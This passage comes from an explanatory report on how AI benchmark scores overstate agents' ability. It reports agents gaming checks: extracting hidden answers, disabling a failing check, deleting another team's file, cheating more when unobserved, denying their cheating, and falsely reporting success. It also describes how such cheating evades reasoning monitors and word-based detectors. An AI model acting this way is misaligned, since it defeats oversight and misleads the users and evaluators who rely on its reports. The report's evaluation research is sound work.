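Although the baseline was only 68%, most of the rejected human patches were probably close to mergeable. The maintainers also rated how far each patch had got towards being mergeable, and the human patches averaged about 90%. METR repeated the analysis counting a patch as a success if it passed the tests and its rating was above 80%, a threshold that about 85% of the human patches met. The agents' scores were still roughly half of what the tests suggested, so minor finishing touches don't fully explain the rejections.

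### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. The most serious were failures of core functionality, where the patch had bugs or didn't resolve the issue. Other patches fixed the issue but broke something else. The mildest were code quality problems, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards. Some rejections had no recorded reason.

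Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more acceptable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 produced barely more acceptable patches than 3.7. Many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed them, but maintainers rejected them for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably poorer code than the Anthropic models.

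METR also estimated each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
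| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 did slightly better than Opus 4 on the tests, but its time horizon based on the maintainers' decisions was only half as long as Opus 4's. These horizons are rough estimates, because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate. Still, they suggest that test results can be misleading about which of two models is better, as well as how good each one is.

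### How much weight the result can bear

The most important limitation is that each agent had only one attempt. Human contributors usually get comments from a maintainer and try again, and the merged human patches had often been revised this way. METR therefore measured the gap between passing the tests and being ready to merge without further work. It doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

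The review conditions were also somewhat artificial. Projects normally run their tests and style checks automatically on each pull request, but METR couldn't keep these running on old versions of the code, so it instead told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader. Since the issues were old, a maintainer might have recognized a human patch and accepted it for that reason, which would have raised the baseline and made the adjusted gap look larger than it was. Some maintainers saw several patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

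The tests might also have failed patches that the maintainers would have accepted, which would make the true gap smaller. METR checked 31 failing patches covering 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue. Correcting for this rate made little difference. But the sample was small, and METR had not chosen it at random. Even if it had, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of almost one in five.

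The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so it's impossible to say whether pytest has higher standards or had a stricter reviewer.

The evidence that the gap was growing is much weaker. Across all five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only models that were state of the art at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, the gap shrank over time.

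The gap between the share of attempts that pass the tests and the share that maintainers would accept can widen just because more attempts pass, as with the retries in the previous section. Even a clear trend would therefore not have shown that passing patches were getting worse. Suppose maintainers would always reject 42% of passing patches after the adjustment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on about 32% of the issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 66%, so the gap would grow from 13 points to 28 over the fifteen months between their releases, which is at least as fast as the growth METR measured.

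This makes it hard to tell how much of the gap is due to Goodhart's law in the strict sense. Developers have tried to raise their benchmark scores, but the tests never covered readability, so some of the gap would exist without that effort.

The 24-point gap comes from a study of agents from 2024 and 2025, the newest of which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, and nobody seems to have published a replication with newer ones, so the gap for current agents could be smaller or larger.

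### An earlier study of harder tasks

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), a smaller study, found that none of the patches it reviewed was ready to merge. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks, including four patches that had passed the tests.

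All four of these patches lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had missing or poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, two had other quality problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole task. So a passing patch was often a useful start, though it still needed work.

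Four patches are too few to establish a rate. If half of all passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would still contain no mergeable ones about one time in sixteen. The reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects, and METR did not hide from them that an agent had written the code. Unlike the maintainers in 2026, they counted missing tests as a fault, but this doesn't explain the result, because every patch had at least two other faults.

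The tasks may explain more. The human solutions in this study changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample, and a longer patch has more places for errors. Both projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing. METR notes that agents may do better in projects with less demanding standards.

### Good patches that fail

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to fix the original SWE-bench from 2023, which included many problems with vague descriptions or overly specific tests. OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed this review. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that only 5–10% of these 500 were flawed.

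In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, even if every problem outside the audit was sound.

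In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. For example, one issue was a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue didn't mention, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue didn't describe. One such problem came from a pull request that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The benchmark's description covered only the third bug, but the tests covered all three.

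OpenAI's audit found false negatives, where tests reject correct code, whereas METR mainly found false positives, where tests pass code that maintainers would reject. METR found only one wrongly failed issue in 27, but this doesn't conflict with OpenAI's audit, which looked specifically at problems that a strong model often failed, where overly strict tests should turn up. Overly lenient tests are more likely among the problems that models pass, most of which the audit didn't cover.

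If all 82 flawed problems were impossible, a perfect agent would score about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress. Some models were also passing problems they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1, which the model had apparently learned from Django's release notes.

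OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. All three reproduced details of some problems or their fixes, sometimes word for word, so they must have been trained on them. This contamination might not show up in a study like METR's. The maintainers had merged the original fixes, so a model that reproduces them could inflate both its test score and the maintainers' acceptance rate without changing the gap between the two.

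OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and a panel of engineers found 249. The engineers named tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for the automated review. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

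Both benchmarks took their tests from old pull requests. OpenAI points out that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with maintainers. The tests were not meant to judge every possible solution.

### Grading by maintainers' criteria

Some newer benchmarks test more than whether the code works. One is *FrontierCode*, which Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, released in June 2026 (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*). More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the criteria that a patch must meet for them to merge it.

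Some criteria are *blockers*, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, including style criteria that wouldn't stop a merge.

Several of the checks address faults that METR and OpenAI found. To check that an agent's own tests are useful, the grader runs them on the unfixed code, where they should fail. Another check limits which files a patch may touch and how much it may change. If a correct solution uses different names from the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests to fit, so a solution like the one in the `get_annotation` case need not fail. A language model also grades qualities such as readability, so those grades are subject to the errors that model judges make.

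One task asks the agent to send every warning in a program through a single new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass, but the maintainer had made this a blocker. If someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line of a multi-line warning would go to the new destination.

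Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in accuracy over other benchmarks, but in one place they describe it as a lower rate of false positives than on SWE-bench Pro, and in another as fewer misclassifications of any kind than on other leading benchmarks. They say only that the figure comes from an analysis of agents' runs. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so an outside check would be valuable.

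Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revised version that also gives zero to runs that found the solution on the internet. In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* introduced larger tasks from more projects, with 43% more blockers. Some blockers test thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a reported bug also fixes the same bug in neighbouring code. The best scores are 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on version 1.1. Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Because the tasks and criteria both changed, these drops don't show how much the stricter criteria alone affected scores.

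The share of patches that were mergeable is at least as high as the 45.5% score, and probably higher, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style.

FrontierCode is still a proxy, because the maintainers wrote their criteria in advance and don't review each patch. It covers more of what maintainers care about than SWE-bench Verified does, but it may be stricter than maintainers are in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project actually merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found subtle mistakes in the merged code. A golden baseline would help here too, by showing how many of the original pull requests fail the blockers. If many did, a low score for an agent would be weaker evidence that a maintainer would reject its work.

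## Passing the check by breaking the rules of the task

A clumsy patch that a maintainer rejects is still an attempt to fix the bug, but some runs pass without attempting the task. Suppose the online shop tests its refund agent on practice orders, and the agent finds a file somebody left behind with the records the database check expects. The agent can then pass by copying those records into the database. The records match, so the check's result is correct, but it doesn't show whether the agent can handle a refund without the file.

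*Cheating* means passing the check in a way that the task's rules forbid or its designers clearly did not intend. Many researchers call this reward hacking, especially when it earns reward in training.

A pass is evidence of ability only if agents that can do the task pass more often than agents that can't. If able agents pass 90% of the time and unable agents pass 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that an agent is able by nine. If a leaked file raises the unable agents' pass rate to 80%, the multiplier falls to about 1.1.

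This calculation doesn't depend on whether the agent understood that it was breaking a rule. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, likewise holds that a measurement's validity depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. It adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because a model that attempts the task as intended can score lower than an equally able model that uses a loophole.

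### One set of runs, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released. METR had planned to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the measure it had used in its study of maintainers. This is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR runs the model on all the tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against task length. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

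METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same agent setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon then depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
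| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

For scale, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and 11,400 hours is about five and a half years.

Invented counts for ten runs at each of four task lengths show how the same data can give such different answers:

| Human time | Honest passes | Honest failures | Passes by cheating |
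|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 64 hours | 1 | 1 | 8 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rates are 90%, 70%, 40% and 10%, and they cross 50% at a horizon of about 10 hours. Without the cheating runs, the rates are 90%, 78%, 67% and 50%, so the horizon is 64 hours, but the last rate comes from only two runs. If cheating counts as success, the rates are 90%, 80%, 80% and 90%. They never fall to 50%, so any horizon is a guess about tasks longer than the ones tested.

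METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. This assumes that the model would have failed if it had followed the rules, which is too harsh if it cheated on tasks it could have done legitimately. The practice can also be too generous, because any cheating that METR misses still counts as success.

Dropping the runs assumes that the remaining runs are typical of those dropped. That is doubtful if agents cheat more on harder tasks, because many of the dropped runs would then be ones that would have failed without cheating. Dropping them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

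Counting cheating as success treats finding a shortcut as the same ability as solving the task. Finding a shortcut can take skill, but whether one exists depends on bugs in the test environment. An estimate of 270 hours is also far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI supplied those scores, and an outsider can't tell how much cheating contributed to them. METR also cautions that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the high rate may partly reflect the test setup. OpenAI had to approve the summary before publication, though METR reports changing no conclusions as a result.

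### How often agents cheat and how often it works

Cheating produces a false positive only when it succeeds. In late 2025, CAISI used a language model to search its old evaluation transcripts for cheating, then had people confirm each successful case. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks.

One of these benchmarks was Cybench, a set of security challenges in which the agent must find a secret string called a flag. On Cybench's 40 tasks, CAISI found four runs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, in which the agent had looked up a published solution. On 498 problems from SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed the tests on five without fixing the underlying problem. In one of these, the bug made an internal check fail, and the agent disabled the check.

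Cheating was more of a problem on CVE-Bench, where agents must attack a server through a particular known vulnerability. Several models produced the required effect on the server without using the vulnerability, and different models often found the loophole in the same task. Across the benchmarks, failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. For example, all 14 models that CAISI checked for flag guessing on Cybench tried it on at least one task, and none ever guessed right.

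Newer models attempt to cheat in roughly one run in ten, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute. The study used cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits on what the agent might attack, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for all five models:

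| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 17%. If the other models had similar numbers of runs, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models. A monitoring model flagged the attempts, and AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated.

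AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. When they did acknowledge the action, they often said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, found a much larger effect on scores. Auditors checked all 1,518 transcripts. When agents were given no instruction against cheating, they passed 41.5% of runs but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The gap of 15.4 percentage points means that 37% of the passes involved cheating.

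Kouremetis contrasts this 37% with CAISI's finding of cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs. However, the 37% is a share of passes, while CAISI's figure is a share of all runs. As a share of all runs, Dreadnode's figure is about 15%, still some fifty times CAISI's. Differences in models, tasks and internet access could all contribute to this gap, so neither figure is a general rate for agents.

### The right result by the wrong procedure

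Suppose the refund agent sends exactly $50 back to the right card, but skips the shop's required step of confirming that the person asking owns the account. The database is correct and the customer is satisfied. The shop would still not want an agent that works this way, because the next person asking might be a thief.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such a run a *corrupt success*. They tested three models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop under written policies. GPT-5 then judged each transcript on whether the agent:

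- followed the policies
- described them accurately
- took the actions it claimed to take
- reported data correctly
- respected what the customer wanted
- answered the customer's questions

A success that failed on any of these points was corrupt.

| Model | Shop: original success | Shop: without corrupt successes | Airline: original success | Airline: without corrupt successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
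| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the setting. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 originally scored above Kimi-K2-Thinking, but scored below it when corrupt successes were excluded. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of shop tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%.

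Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline setting and agreed with the judge on about 94% of them. This is evidence that most of the violations the judge flagged were real, but it gives no estimate of how many the judge missed. Another limitation is that GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as those of other models.

The category also includes more than cheating. Many of the violations were false statements to customers about policies, prices or flights, which may have been errors, and in the scoring a small misstatement counts as much as a forbidden refund. An evaluator who cares mainly about dangerous actions would therefore find fewer corrupt successes. If a task has no written procedure, the two policy criteria can't apply, so evaluators would have to rely on the other four.

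### Reading transcripts and closing loopholes

Cheating often leaves the final result looking normal, so a reviewer usually has to check the steps the agent took. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Manual review takes a lot of work, so evaluators also use language models to search transcripts, though these models make errors too.

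Reading only a model's written reasoning would miss many cases of cheating. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of unauthorized action in 40% of its cases. In other cases, AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then do it anyway. Tool calls and their results are better evidence because they record what the model did.

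Evaluators can also prevent agents from passing by breaking the rules. SWE-bench Verified's grader restores the original test files before running them, so the agents in CAISI's transcripts that edited the tests gained nothing from it. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to the test environment cut the rate of exploits from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing agents' success at the tasks.

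*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tested 1,860 command-line tasks by telling three models to look for ways to pass them without solving them. The models found at least one way for 409 tasks, or 22%. Because the models were told to cheat, this figure measures how vulnerable the tasks are, not how often an agent would cheat unprompted.

Telling agents not to cheat helps, but transcript review is still necessary. In the Dreadnode study, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the instructions. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system, so a reviewer who looked only for web searches would have overestimated the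 improvement.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Another way to detect cheating is to plant a shortcut and record whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced this method with text-based games. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied it to 89 practical programming and command-line tasks. It added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each task, and installed software that logs any access to those files, so no person or model has to interpret the transcript.

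They ran five agents with no warning and with four increasingly specific ones. These are the shares of runs in which an agent opened the planted files:

| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "There may be an information leak" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
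| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The column headings paraphrase the warnings. Roth and colleagues consider the first, vague warning the most realistic, because evaluators usually don't know which loopholes their tasks contain. With that warning, the agent that opened the files least often still did so in more than a tenth of runs. Agents also opened them more often on harder tasks, which is a reason to doubt time horizons calculated by dropping the cheating runs.

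Roth and colleagues describe the method as "sound but not complete". It detects every access to the planted files, but an agent that finds some other loophole counts as honest, so they call their rates lower bounds on reward hacking.

"Sound" needs a qualification, because opening a file is not always cheating, especially without a warning. The paper says the folder's README tells agents to stay out, but the README text it reproduces only explains what the folder contains. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. A user might accept that, but an evaluator measuring unaided ability would have to discard the run. The last two columns, where the agent had explicit instructions, are much stronger evidence of rule-breaking.

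The results also depend heavily on the kind of shortcut. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description, so a model can pass only by cheating. The models cheated on 78–100% of those tasks, but on at most 2% of tasks in another benchmark, EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench. The rate from any one of these evaluations is therefore not a reliable measure of a model's general tendency to cheat.

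### Rates below 1% and above 60%

The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

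The definition of cheating in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

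The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, and it shows that frequent cheating in these scenarios is avoidable. The difference between 0.8% and 1.1% probably means little. A low average also doesn't rule out frequent cheating in a particular scenario, since a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%.

Even a very low rate of cheating can distort results on hard tasks. If an agent honestly solves 1% of a very difficult benchmark and passes another 0.8% by cheating, then 44% of its passes come from cheating. The rate may be higher on such tasks than in Gray Swan's scenarios. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

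Gray Swan had reported 4.1% for both Claude models, but another test found a gap between them. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark.

peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated less when it knew it was in a test. In one environment with a planted shortcut, it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. With an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work, but they suggest that a model able to recognize a test could cheat more in ordinary use than its score implies.

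METR had raised a similar concern in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

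## Agents that report success after the task has failed

An agent's closing message is the most easily obtained proxy for its success, and in ordinary use it is often the only one the user sees. In the refund example, the agent could tell the customer that the refund had gone through even though its refund call had returned an error. This would be a *false success*, a run in which the agent says the task is complete but the final state of the environment shows that it isn't.

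How often agents claim success after failing varies widely by type of task. In one large collection of customer-service runs, more than a third of the failures ended with a claim of success, compared with less than 1% of failed runs by agents writing formal proofs. Much of the difference seems to come from whether an agent can run a check that closely matches the final grader, and whether it looks at the result before it reports.

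### Claims of success in customer service

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, collected 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench. This successor to τ-bench adds simulated phone company customers to the airline and online shop customers. The benchmark compares the final state of the environment with the state the task calls for, so the agent's words don't affect whether a run passes. In total, 1,730 runs failed.

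Advani sorted the failed runs by matching their closing messages against two lists of phrases. One list had claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set". The other had admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human". Advani counted a run as a false success if its message matched only the first list, and as an honest failure if it matched only the second. There were 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs, whose messages matched both lists or neither.

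Human annotators checked the labels on 100 of the false successes and 100 of the honest failures, and agreed with 92 and 91 of them, respectively. Advani left the ambiguous runs out of this check, so those runs may include some false successes.

The label also covers more than invented results. Suppose a customer asks for two changes, and the agent makes one and truthfully confirms it. The run fails, the message contains "has been", and the run counts as a false success. All 17 disagreements with the annotators concerned hedged or mixed wording, which suggests that they mostly judged the message and did not check each action it mentioned. The number of runs in which the agent described something that never happened is therefore probably below 616. (The next section covers reports of steps that the agent never took.)

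False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The two Claude models were at 30–35%, and the Gemini models and GLM-5 at roughly 40–50%. Advani read the Qwen model's written reasoning and found that it tended to argue that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had. One model is too few to conclude that reasoning makes false success more likely, but this result shows that reasoning doesn't reliably prevent it.

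### Failures, runs and claims

These percentages are shares of failed runs. A user who has just read "your refund has been processed" needs a different figure, the share of such claims that are false. Advani's counts allow an estimate if we assume that every successful run also ended with a claim of success:

| | Airline and shop | Phone company | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 5,826 | 4,050 | 9,876 |
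| Failed runs | 1,288 | 442 | 1,730 |
| False successes | 601 | 15 | 616 |
| As a share of failures | 47% | 3% | 36% |
| As a share of all runs | 10.3% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| As a share of claims of success | 11.7% | 0.4% | 7.0% |

Under the same assumption, the 6.2% is also the gap in percentage points between the agents' claimed success rate and the rate the benchmark measured. If all 361 ambiguous runs were false successes, the share of claims that are false would rise from 7.0% to 10.7%. That share would also be higher if some successful agents never claimed success.

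False successes were 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the phone company tasks. In the phone tasks, the simulated customer can also check the phone, so an agent that wrongly announces a fix may hear that it still doesn't work. The phrase lists might suit troubleshooting less well, but this can't explain most of the difference, because another 18% of the phone failures were ambiguous and counting them all as false successes would raise the rate to only about 21%. The phone tasks also differ from the others in many other ways, and Advani treats the effect of a second checker as a hypothesis.

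Advani also studied AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps for email, payments, shopping and music. Its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they never wrote "fail", along with runs that ended without a status. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs (76%), the agent had reported success. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are all old by now, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents.

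AppWorld still shows how much the denominator matters. The two remaining designs reported success 2,014 times, and 71% of these reports were false, about ten times the share on tau2-bench. As a share of failed runs, however, false reports were only about twice as common on AppWorld. The two comparisons differ mainly because most AppWorld runs failed, while 82% of tau2-bench runs succeeded. If an agent always claims success, the share of its claims that are false equals its failure rate. About 76% of the AppWorld runs with a status had failed, so a report of success lowered the estimated chance of failure only from 76% to 71%.

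### Current coding agents

Newer models also make false claims on hard tasks. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine models programming projects of 5 to 15 steps. Each step required several hours of work and built on the code the agent had already written. Zeng and colleagues labelled a sample of 2,157 final reports. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no shortcoming. In another 26%, it named specific failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway.

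Agents had failed 57% of the steps they reported as complete without naming a gap, compared with 65% of all steps. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 26% and 43%, so its reports were somewhat informative. For Grok 4.7, they were 82% and 86%. Agents rarely stopped because they were out of time, since only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit.

A step in this benchmark fails if any of its checks fails, so some of the false reports of success may describe work that was nearly right. A developer would judge those reports less harshly than a report of a refund that never happened. But each step builds on the code from the previous one, and steps passed only 14% of the time after a failed step, compared with 70% after a passed one.

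### Five model judges and a word counter

An evaluator without access to the final state might use a model as a judge. Advani tested this approach on a sample of tau2-bench runs with five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Some prompts left out the closing message, some left out everything the agent had said, and some gave the judge a checklist or asked it to go through the run turn by turn. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions.

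Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed separated false from true successes best of any combination, with an AUROC of 0.64. It scored 0.58 with the closing message and 0.63 with the full specification. Most of these judges are models from 2024 and early 2025, and the newest one did best, so current models may well do better.

The judges seem to have relied heavily on the agent's own claim about whether it had succeeded. On a 0-to-1 scale of how likely a run was to have failed, three of them scored runs that ended in confident language 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs in which the agent admitted failing.

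Advani's much simpler alternative was a small statistical model that counted the words and two-word phrases in closing messages and learned which ones were associated with false success. On tasks it had not seen in training, it reached an AUROC of 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were wrong. In a batch of 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, reviewers would read 100 runs and find about 50 of the 70.

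Advani compares the detector's 72% recall with 13% for the best judge at the same flag rate, but false successes were much more common in the judge's sample. The reported precision and recall imply that they made up about 45% of that sample and 7% of the detector's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its sample could have caught only about 22% of the false successes in it. The AUROCs, 0.83 for the detector and 0.64 for the judge, are a fairer comparison and still favour the detector.

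The AppWorld results add little to this because every run in the comparison had failed. Advani reports an AUROC of 0.54 for the best judge and 0.95 for the detector, but a perfect judge would have given every run the same verdict and scored 0.5. The detector learned to tell failed runs that reported success from those that reported failure, which the status field already shows.

The word-counting detector also depends on familiar wording. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67. A simpler version of the model recovered to 0.83 after seeing 100 examples of each kind from the new domain. In another test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success. This made all 50 runs false successes, but the detector flagged only 10. Advani recommends using the detector to choose which runs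 to review, which takes little compute. It is poorly suited to uses where an agent might learn to evade it by changing its wording.

### Formal proofs, where false claims are rare

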